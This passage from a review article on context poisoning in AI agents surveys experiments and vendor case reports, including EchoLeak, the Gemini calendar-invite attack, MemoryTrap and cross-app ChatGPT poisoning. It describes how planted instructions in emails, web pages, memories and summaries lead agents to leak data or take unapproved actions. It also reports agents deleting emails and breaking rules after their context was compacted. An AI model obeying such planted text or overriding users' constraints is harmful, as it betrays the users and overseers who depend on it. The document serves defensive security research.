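1 − (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) ≈ 0.89.

They actually caught 76.9%, because the later checks mostly found errors that the first had already found. The reports' quality was also rated lower with early checks than with the final check, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower ratings to cases in which a check removed a false figure but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one.

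### A workflow in which planted text faded

Errors do not always survive a long workflow. For *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) worked with the security company Lakera to test AI-Q, a research assistant from the chip company NVIDIA. AI-Q searches uploaded documents and the web, summarises the results, revises the summary with further searches and formats a report. It always follows the same steps, so no orchestrator decides what to do next.

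The team put direct attacks in the user's request and added indirect attacks to the search results after retrieval. This avoided having to write documents that the search would find, but it meant assuming a retrieval rate of 100%. The team scored each attack from 0 (failed) to 1 (succeeded) after the first summary, after the revision and in the final report. They ran the system 2,310 times, testing 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios and repeating each attack five times.

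The average score for direct attacks rose slightly, from 0.42 after the first summary to 0.44 in the final report, while the score for indirect attacks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. That drop contrasts with the 99% relay rate in the simulated chain, probably because AI-Q's later steps receive more evidence. New search results can dilute a planted passage, whereas a user's request guides the whole report. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

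The type of attack may matter too. Several indirect attacks tried to add something unrelated to the report, such as a phishing link or the words "SYSTEM COMPROMISED". A model revising a report on cystic fibrosis has more reason to remove such additions than to remove a false statement about the disease. Of the two scenarios that involved false facts, the medical one never succeeded, and the financial one, which tried to insert wrong company figures, succeeded at least once. Scores for this category were comparatively low throughout, but two scenarios are not enough to show how false facts fade in general.

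Ghosh and colleagues then added an instruction to the final step not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. This cut the average score by about half for a few of the attacks that had worked best, but each of these scenarios still had at least one fully successful attack. The team did not measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful. The scores are approximate because many came from a model acting as judge, whose scores exactly matched people's on 76.8% of a sample of 99 reports.

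A separate experiment combined similar instructions with a guard model, a small model that screens text for harmful content. The combination reduced the success rate of 2,200 attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%. The attacks were harmful user requests, such as topics that called for hateful or violent content, so the result provides little evidence about protection against a poisoned document.

### Errors in a group of agents

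In some systems, agents repeatedly read one another's messages, so an error can return to an agent from several others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built small teams of agents with six popular frameworks for multi-agent software. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error.

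The notice was part of the first agent's system instructions, which agents normally have reason to trust, so the researchers also planted false claims in ordinary messages. A bare false claim rarely affected the final result. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted the result in 77–100% of tasks in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The wording of an error can therefore matter as much as how the agents are connected.

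How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a manager coordinates the other agents, an error that began with the manager spread to the whole team. An error that began with a worker had an average infection rate of 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. It spread much less than in the simulated chain, perhaps because the managers in these teams did not depend on a single worker's report.

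Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula similar to those for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. Let β be the chance that a message from a colleague who has adopted it persuades the reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β sⱼ(t))],

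where the product covers every colleague j whose messages agent i reads. In teams where everyone read everyone's messages, the best fit for β was 0.37. An agent with one misled colleague would then have a 37% chance of adopting the error in the next round. With three misled colleagues, the chance would be 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

The formula counts each colleague as a separate attempt at persuasion, even if all three are repeating the same message. A careful reader would not treat these as three pieces of evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) recommends that designers explicitly separate first-hand evidence from repetition. In its experiments, honest agents sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left the group.

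Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from their formula: an error should grow at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network of agents feeds back on itself. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4. A one-way chain has no feedback, so ρ is 0 and the error should not grow. Yet in the researchers' own test, a codeword planted in a one-way chain of five agents reached 92% of them. The rule therefore can't establish that a chain is safe, and Xie and colleagues themselves call it a heuristic.

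Their defence is a "governance layer", a program that sits between the agents and records the history of each claim. It splits every message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and sends back claims that contradict them. In the fastest mode, it labels everything else as uncertain and lets it through. In the strictest mode, it first has GPT-4o-mini check the uncertain claims against a knowledge base the researchers built.

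Across three frameworks, the final result was free of the planted error in 89% of runs in the fastest governance mode and 94% in the strictest. The figure was 32% when each agent instead reviewed its own messages before sending them. In a separate test, teams with no defence avoided the error in only 2% of runs. The 32% average covers both disguised attacks and bare false claims, which often fail anyway. On the disguised attacks alone, self-review worked about 6% of the time and the fastest governance mode about 86%.

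A defence can also block an error by stopping the work. AGrail, another method in the comparison, kept the error out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable result without the error. In the governance layer's fastest mode, 88% of runs did. That mode used about 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds for each such result, compared with 13,000 tokens and 92 seconds for self-review. The strictest mode used 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds.

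Blocking was essential, since only 3% of runs avoided the error when the researchers kept the checks but removed the program's ability to hold back or return a claim. Results were less consistent in LangGraph, where the fastest mode stopped only 58% of the attacks presented as company policy. The shop's forgery would be this kind of attack. If the governance layer had already confirmed the 30-day rule, it could return the sub-agent's 90-day claim as a contradiction. If it had no confirmed rule, the fastest mode would label the claim and pass it on, and the orchestrator would still have to decide whether to pay.

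## Experiments on memory, summaries and long sessions

An agent's report usually reaches the next agent within minutes, but a saved note can wait for months. The shop's note, "Refund period: 90 days", did its damage a week after the assistant wrote it. To do harm in a later session, corrupted text has to get into memory, stay there, come back in response to a new question and influence the answer. As in a chain of agents, the rates multiply:

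P(later harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved).

The delay comes mainly from retrieval. The note has no effect on a question about delivery times, so nothing happens until someone asks about refunds. By then the forged file may be gone, and the assistant has only a short statement in its own words. Some systems also periodically merge old notes, and a merged note may keep a claim but lose the limits its source placed on it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

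### One message left in memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that one user could plant records that misled an agent when other users later asked it questions. The attack took several messages. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same with one message.

The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with MemoryOS, a program that saves each exchange and groups exchanges by topic. The researchers filled the memory with invented conversations from 19 subject areas, then sent a message about a target topic that also contained a command. They had tuned the command to make the model give a fixed reply whenever the message appeared in its context. Next, they added harmless conversations on other subjects and asked roughly 50 questions on the target topic. They repeated the whole process with ten random seeds.

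MemoryOS returned the planted message for 61% of the first questions on the topic. Over the first 50 questions, the rate was 35%, because newer material competed with it. The overall retrieval rate was 46.5%, and the model gave the attacker's reply in 76.6% of the cases where it received the message:

0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356.

The attack therefore worked on about 36% of questions. On another memory system, MemGPT, it worked on 18%.

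The attacker in this experiment could not read or edit the memory but had access to the internals of the answering model. Without that access, the attack often failed. A command tuned on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked on a fine-tuned copy, but it worked on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions only if the researchers also tuned it on a second Qwen model. A command tuned on Qwen and Mistral models never worked on Llama.

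The attacker's message also has to end up in a memory that the assistant searches when answering the victim's questions. If the shop keeps a separate memory for each customer, a fraudster who chats with the assistant corrupts only their own. Tian and colleagues describe a way around this, in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the message during the victim's session. Their fixed reply was an insult and a refusal to answer, which any customer would notice. The results show that a planted command can survive in memory, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would treat a plausible false note as true.

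### False memories from a document

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied plausible notes and stronger models. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with an assistant. The document contains instructions to save a false memory about the user, for example that they always want exported files uploaded to a particular address. The instructions are a prompt injection, but the saved memory looks like an ordinary preference.

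The team tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models. When the assistant decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user's tastes and opinions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For false memories intended to change what an agent does, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates were generally lower when a separate program chose what to save.

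The researchers measured the later stages by putting false memories into the store themselves, alongside harmless ones, and starting new conversations. A model that selected relevant memories picked the false one for 90–98% of questions on the same subject and 3–18% of unrelated questions. When the false memory was retrieved for a related question, it changed conversations in 42–85% of cases and agents' actions in 60–89%, depending on the model.

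The 60% figure was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had saved only 6.5% of such memories. It therefore resisted mostly when writing memories. Sonnet would often have acted on a note that another program had written, or that an older model had saved before an upgrade. A test of writing alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

When the researchers combined all the stages, attacks on agents' actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for related questions and at most 5% of the time for unrelated ones. How often models wrote to memory also depended on the software around them. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's products, but less in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's, which present documents and memory tools differently. This is evidence of compositional risk, since whether a model is safe with a given document can depend on the product it runs in.

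Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but does not give a general success rate.

### A summary that became an instruction

A planted instruction can reach memory even if the assistant never decides to save it. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, demonstrated this with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, Amazon's service uses a language model to summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions. It then inserts the summary into the instructions for that user's later sessions, for up to a year.

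In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. The page contained hidden instructions for the summariser, and the assistant's reply showed no sign of them. When the session ended, the summariser copied the instructions into its summary as if they were one of the session's goals. Days later, the user asked the assistant to book a trip. It made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server without telling the user.

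The attacker had no access to the memory, and each user's memory was separate. The attack worked because the summariser moved text from a web page, which the assistant had reason to distrust, into the part of the context with the most authority. Testing only the conversation would not have revealed the attack, because the assistant gave a helpful answer about parks.

Unit 42 showed that the attack was possible with Amazon's Nova Premier model and default prompts, but gave no success rate. The team did not enable Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional protection. Amazon responded that Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in features could stop this particular attack, and also recommended filtering content, restricting which sites an agent can read and monitoring its behaviour. Some of the products it recommended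 are made by its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Neither company published measurements of how well these protections work against this attack.

### Safety rules that disappear without an attacker

When the history of a long session approaches the limit of the context window, many agents replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent may then break that rule.

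The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) lists the loss of rules in summaries among the risks of memory and cites two sources. One is a February 2026 post on X by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who wrote that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting, and then watched it delete emails from her inbox. The other is *When Refusals Fail*, by Hadeliya and colleagues, which found that models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens but did not study summaries. The review's direct evidence for lost rules was therefore one person's account of one incident, which cannot establish that the summary caused the failure. Several research teams have since tested the idea.

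In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. When they were given no rule, they took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes, since most of the requests were otherwise unobjectionable. An analysis of five of the models also included episodes where an attacker tried to get the rule removed. It found no violations in the 90 episodes where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 38% of the 315 episodes where it did not.

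Chen deliberately used very short summaries. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%, so the 30% figure probably overstates the problem for systems with longer summaries. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing secrets. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the effect of shortening a history from the effect of losing the rules. Agents never overstepped their authority with the full history or with a summary that kept the rules, but did so in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the rules.

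Chen also had some models work from summaries that other models had written:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The percentages are violation rates for company policies. Each cell covers only 15 episodes, but the choice of summariser made a large difference. GLM-5.1 looks safe when it writes its own summaries, but a developer could lose that safety by having another model write them, even if the agent stayed the same. Testing the agent with its full history would not reveal the problem, because no model violated a policy in that condition.

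### How often real summaries lose rules

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox incident with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when prompted to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The two figures are not perfectly comparable because the prompt to continue came only after compaction.

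The summary omitted the user's constraint in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint (8%). Repeating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries also changed the task. In one session, the summary misstated the request as well as omitting information, turning a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

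In a larger test by Wang and colleagues, summaries and other forms of compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that compaction kept 81% in 44 real coding sessions with 269 constraints. The gap probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues usually inserted a single constraint at the start of a long history, often assembled from separate conversations, and mostly tested small or open-weight models. The real sessions came from Claude Code, and their users' instructions were part of the work.

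Summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, which makes the 81% average less reassuring for safety. An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the files it has written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Losses also accumulate, because each summary is based on the previous one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Salle and colleagues could not show that the omissions caused cheating, because the cheating had begun before the first summary.

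Occasionally a summary contains text that nobody supplied. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a training run in which, around the time of a compaction, a model invented instructions for itself, including a persona that valued nature above human civilisation. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour and called such cases extremely rare.

A summary that omits a rule is corrupted in the sense that matters here, because the agent relies on it as a complete account of its instructions. The omission fits awkwardly with definitions of context poisoning based on a false statement that the model keeps using, since there is no such statement. Gemini's imaginary goals fit those definitions better. An attacker can also cause the omission deliberately. Chen planted text in the agent's material with an instruction for the summariser to leave the rule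 out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not follow the first version of this instruction, but a version chosen to suit that model led to violations in 65% of episodes.

### Comparing the defences

One defence is to label stored text with its origin. In the abstract of the conference talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, which builds tools for agents, reports testing a warning that another agent had written the stored context and that it might be out of date. Argha says the warning cut "one class of context contamination" from 88.8% to 33.3%. The abstract does not give the models, the number of trials or the kind of contamination. The percentages would fit as few as nine trials per condition (8 of 9 and 3 of 9), if 88.8% was truncated rather than rounded. Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls the result a large improvement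 but "a terrible security boundary", which is fair, since the contamination rate was still 33.3% with the warning.

The rows of the next table come from different tests, so they show the effect of each defence but not which defence is best.

| Defence | What counted as a failure | Without it | With it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the text's origin (Argha) | One kind of contamination | 88.8% | 33.3% | Models and number of trials not stated |
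| Tags marking documents as untrusted (Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5) | Saving a false memory | 99.8% | 4.6% | 69.6% still saved by GPT-5.4 |
| Optimised instructions on what not to save (Pulipaka and colleagues, Kimi K2.6) | Saving a false memory | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% once the attack was adapted |
| Prompt Guard, a classifier, at retrieval (Tian and colleagues) | Giving the attacker's reply | 35.6% | 26.7% | Most attacks still worked |
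| Perplexity filter (Tian and colleagues) | Giving the attacker's reply | 35.6% | 0% | Rejected 71.8% of harmless memories |
| Separate list of the user's constraints (Wang and colleagues) | Choosing an answer that broke a constraint | About 46% | 4–7% | Questions had only two answers |
| Rules kept out of compaction (Chen) | Breaking a rule | 30% | 0% | 17% when an attacker posed as the operator |

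The best results came from keeping users' rules away from the summariser. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect constraints from the user's messages and append them to every summary. Chen copied the rules back in word for word after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the legitimate requests in a separate test. However, the rules are still only text in the context, so a forged message can cancel them. Labelling the rules as the operator's own reduced violations under that attack only from 17% to 10%.

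Labelling text with its origin cannot restore what a summary has deleted. When Chen marked outside material as untrusted, agents broke rules 43% of the time after compaction, compared with 40% without the marking. Labels are more useful when the text is kept. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that storing each memory's level of authority beside it eliminated the unauthorised actions in the experiment on merged notes.

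Checks made when a memory is first saved have trouble catching notes that look harmless, such as the shop's. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* describes MemPoison, a 1,227-case benchmark that exposed weaknesses in defences relying only on these checks. Some memories became harmful only later, in combination with others.

There is less evidence on removing bad memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another experiment in which memories that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while deleting contradicted entries maintained accuracy. Deleting them requires the system to detect the contradiction. In a test called STALE, later evidence made a memory out of date without explicitly contradicting it, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 55.2%. One live service rejected a corrected entry as a duplicate before it reached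 the program that resolves contradictions. In the shop, that would mean discarding "Refund period: 30 days" because it closely resembles the false note.

Neither InjecMEM nor *Hidden in Memory* reports testing expiry dates or rollback to an earlier state. InjecMEM's falling retrieval rate suggests that age alone weakens a planted message slowly. A one-month expiry date would not have stopped a refund a week later. Rollback would remove the note if staff knew when the assistant had saved it, but it would not remove any copies elsewhere.

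## Case reports and red-team tests of deployed products

Most of the experiments so far used systems that researchers had assembled themselves, so a vendor's own safeguards might have stopped the attacks. Security researchers have also attacked real products and reported what they found to the vendors. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, corrupted text entered through an email, a calendar invitation, a software package and a connected app.

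### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. Only people inside an organisation can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email when it answers a question. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft that one email could make Copilot leak internal data, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

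*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker's email got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier because its instructions read like an ordinary business request. When the employee who received it later asked Copilot about a subject that matched the email, Copilot's search retrieved it. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer, which the employee's browser contacted automatically. A filter for outside links missed this one because of how it was written. The browser would contact only approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, forwarded the request to the attacker.

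Aim called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that questions on various topics did this, but gives no retrieval rate.

Aim calls the underlying failure an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot's designers had let outside emails and internal files into the same context, assuming the classifier would remove any dangerous instructions first. The attack could have exposed anything in that context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched.

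Some of the weaknesses were component risks. For example, a tester could have found the gap in the link filter by testing the filter alone. The list of approved sites and the Teams service are harder to fault separately, since each did what its designers intended, but together they let data out. In a short post, Willison (2025) describes a more general combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. As in Spera's conjunctive rules, all three conditions must be present for data to leak in this way.

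Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. Aim published its findings in June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. In the academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say only that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. They also call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use, although the only known attackers were the researchers who reported it. Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so the main novelty was that the victim did not have to click a link.

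Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should not use emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This would have blocked the attack, but Copilot would also have ignored some relevant messages. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, and the caption of their table of defences describes it as theoretical, although a note to the table mentions "full coverage in our tests".

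### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Google's Gemini assistants use an orchestrator and agents for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and smart-home devices. Google had protected this design by allowing only the orchestrator to start an agent and by keeping each agent's context private, so that the orchestrator received only the agent's output.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used that output to bypass both protections. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent reported the title, and the instructions entered the orchestrator's context. After the user's next message, even a simple thank-you, the orchestrator started a different agent and opened the windows in the user's home.

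The design assumed that an agent's output was safe for the orchestrator to read if the rest of the agent's context stayed private. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, sub-agents' reports were a problem because they left out warning signs. Here the attack got through because the report accurately repeated the title of a real invitation.

Nassi and colleagues also turned on a boiler, deleted a calendar event, streamed a user's video through Zoom, and extracted meeting titles and an email's subject line. They used only their own accounts and devices. A stranger's invitation appears in a calendar automatically only under certain settings, but these are the default, and the researchers expect most users to keep them. They recorded the attacks on video but did not report how often each one worked.

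Nassi and colleagues distinguish short-term context poisoning, which affects a single session, from long-term memory poisoning, which changes Gemini's "Saved Info". The assistant also uses Saved Info in later sessions. An attack on the memory has to begin with short-term poisoning, because the planted instructions must enter a session before Gemini can save anything from them. The distinction roughly matches MITRE's distinction between threads and memory.

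The evidence is weaker for the long-term kind, because the team cited an earlier blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and did not repeat the attack. The team counted 14 attack scenarios in all, but it relied on other results for phishing and a self-spreading worm and described no separate demonstration of either.

### How the Gemini study rated the risk

To rate the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for cybersecurity in cars. A scenario's impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge and preparation time that the attacker needs, and how much the user has to do. Going by the paper's description, a typical attack scores

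(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

A likelihood score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a level of risk. The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but ten of the 14 threats it lists are in that range, which is 71%. "Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to carry out, not that anyone is likely to try it, so the percentage should not be read as a chance of harm.

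None of the ten factors measures how long the damage lasts, although OWASP treats persistence as central to ASI06. A false memory that biases an assistant's advice for months could get the same rating as a single false remark. The only long-term scenario of the 14, disinformation planted in memory, received the lowest rating.

The researchers then estimated the risk that would remain after five countermeasures, such as asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data. They assumed that an attacker would now need a cluster of specialised processors, expertise in AI, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation:

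(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17.

This is just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and no scenario was then above medium risk. One more point on any factor would have raised most of the six medium risks to high. The team did not test the countermeasures, so the improvement depends on its guess about what attackers would need.

After receiving the findings in February 2025, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers for planted instructions. It reran the original attacks with variations and said the defences held, but its statement gives no success rates. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that attackers could again use a calendar invitation to reach private data through Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), this flaw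 has also been mitigated. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the planted text as simple. Google's fixes were not identical to the five countermeasures in the estimate, so Miggo's attack did not test the estimate directly, but it is a reason to doubt that getting past such defences takes months and a cluster of processors.

### Bad advice from Claude Code's memory

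MemoryTrap, a flaw in Claude Code, required the victim to install something, whereas EchoLeak and the Gemini attacks required only a message to the victim. Researchers at the networking company Cisco prepared a software project and asked Claude Code to set it up. Claude Code offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. Installing a package can run code on the user's computer, a danger that long predates AI assistants. The code rewrote Claude Code's memory files for every project, along with a settings file that added text to each of the user's requests.

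Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt, the part of the context that holds the product's basic instructions. The design treated everything in the file as coming from the user. As in Unit 42's attack on the travel assistant, an outsider's text ended up in the part of the context with the most authority.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude Code did so every time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep an API key, which works like a password for a program, Claude Code recommended putting it in the project's shared code and gave no warning. The poisoned memory carried over to other projects and later sessions, and remained after the computer restarted.

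In Claude Code version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the problem but gives no test results for the new version. In OWASP's article on MemoryTrap, the co-leader of ASI06 calls the change the right fix for the path the team found, and asks how many other tools still trust stored text in the same way.

Anthropic also disputed how much of this was its responsibility. In its view, a computer's user is fully trusted, programs running under the user's account may change settings and memories, and users have to check what they install. This is a strong objection to treating MemoryTrap as mainly a memory problem, because an attacker who can run code on someone's computer could also steal files directly. But poisoning the memory disguises the attack and helps it persist, since the notes are stored outside the project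 and remain if the user deletes the project. A developer who follows the advice may expose the key to everyone who can read the code.

How far such a note can spread is less certain. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler of Cisco, describes a single poisoned memory spreading across sessions, users and sub-agents. Cisco's own report demonstrates spread across sessions and projects, but mentions the user's teammates only as people who might be affected.

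### One ChatGPT app that affected another

Since late 2025, outside developers have been able to offer apps that run inside ChatGPT. Several apps can share one conversation, so the model can find a flight with one and add it to a calendar with another. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026.

For *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) wrote a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that finds hotels. A user who had connected both asked the first app about Tokyo and got a genuine list of attractions. The app also used an official function, which lets apps ask the model follow-up questions, to add a message to the conversation claiming that the user was really going to Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, the model told the hotel app to search in Osaka. In a second version, the model called the hotel app immediately, although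 the user had not asked for hotels.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, after a program that has more authority than the attacker and misuses it on the attacker's behalf. The attractions app could not operate the hotel app, but the model could operate both. The system treated the apps' messages as parts of one conversation and did not track which app had written what, so the model applied one app's claim to a request meant for the other.

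Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, although one model needed a reworded message. The paper marks each result only with a tick and reports "multiple" sessions per model, so the success rate is unknown. The team also found two undocumented options that hid the message from the user and gave it the priority of a system instruction. The attack worked without them, and a search of the published apps' code found no outside developer using them.

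Wang and colleagues argue that an OpenAI reviewer would miss the attack, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its developer's server after approval. This is plausible but untested, since they never submitted their app for review. Their hotel app also had only one simple search function. A traveller would see a list of hotels in Osaka and might well notice the mistake before paying, whereas a changed account number would be harder to spot.

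OpenAI received the report in March 2026 and classified it as out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. In May the function and the undocumented options were still available to every connected app. Wang and colleagues recommend removing the options, labelling each app's messages and asking the user before text from one app triggers a call to another, but they did not test these measures.

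They oppose removing the function itself because they say this would break a substantial fraction of existing apps. By their own count, 75 of the 888 apps (8%) used it. Their stronger argument is that closing one route would leave others open. They tried ten routes by which an app might influence GPT 5.5 Thinking, and four worked, including the descriptions that apps supply for their own tools. In the same test, however, the model followed none of the instructions they hid in an app's structured results, even though the text reached it. This suggests that how a model is trained can matter as well as how the platform is built.

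### Is cross-app poisoning more than prompt injection?

Wang and colleagues identify three properties that distinguish what they call "cross-app context poisoning" from ordinary prompt injection. The planted text persists in the shared context and can influence every later turn. It takes effect through a different app that the user calls later. It also arrives through functions the platform gives every connected app, rather than through a web page or document the model reads. They concede that it is still a variant of indirect prompt injection with the same root cause, the lack of a reliable boundary between sources in the context.

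Two of these properties also appear in the Gemini attack, where the invitation's text stayed in the context until a later message and then took effect through a different agent. The delivery route is more distinctive, but it mainly determines who can carry out the attack, and what happens in the context afterwards is much the same.

The effect on another app is probably the most useful of the three for deciding whether this is a compositional risk. The hotel app's developer could test it and find nothing wrong, because it correctly answered a valid request for hotels in Osaka. A reviewer who saw the attractions app's message would notice the problem, so part of the risk lies in one component. But the damage the message can do depends on which other apps a user has connected, and neither developer controls that combination. Wang and colleagues point out that the user would probably blame the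 hotel app or assume that ChatGPT had hallucinated, and neither reaction would lead anyone to the attractions app, which caused the error.

### A year of red-team tests at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI red team based its June 2026 update on twelve months of tests against deployed agent systems. The team observed indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency" and often found them combined, with outside content as the most reliable entry point. Contaminating a session with data planted early on was highly effective. It was also hard to detect, because no single step looked clearly abnormal and most of the systems could not analyse behaviour over the whole session.

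The red team most consistently exploited a different failure, the bypassing of human approval, which it saw at "very high frequency". Some people had approved so many requests that they stopped checking them. In other tests, the attackers divided a harmful action into steps, none of which clearly needed review. This matters for the other cases because Google relied partly on confirmations to protect Gemini, and the user in Cisco's test approved the installation that led to the poisoned memory. Microsoft's finding suggests that a confirmation should count as a partial defence, though it does not show that Google's confirmations fail.

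The red team also found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on details of how a system worked, which it could often get by asking the system. Such details can include the rules for when an agent seeks approval. The Gemini study's estimate of the remaining risk assumed that attackers would find it very hard to learn about the safeguards, which may be too optimistic.

Microsoft gives no counts for these descriptions. "High frequency" could mean that most attempts succeeded, or that most systems failed at least once after many attempts. The team saw approval bypasses more often than memory poisoning, but readers can't tell how much more often. Even exact counts would reflect attacks by experts, who can keep trying until something works. Microsoft also mentions in the update that the tests disproved some of the team's earlier predictions, but does not identify them. A list of attacks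 that turned out to be rare or ineffective would help defenders decide what to fix first.

### Existence without frequency

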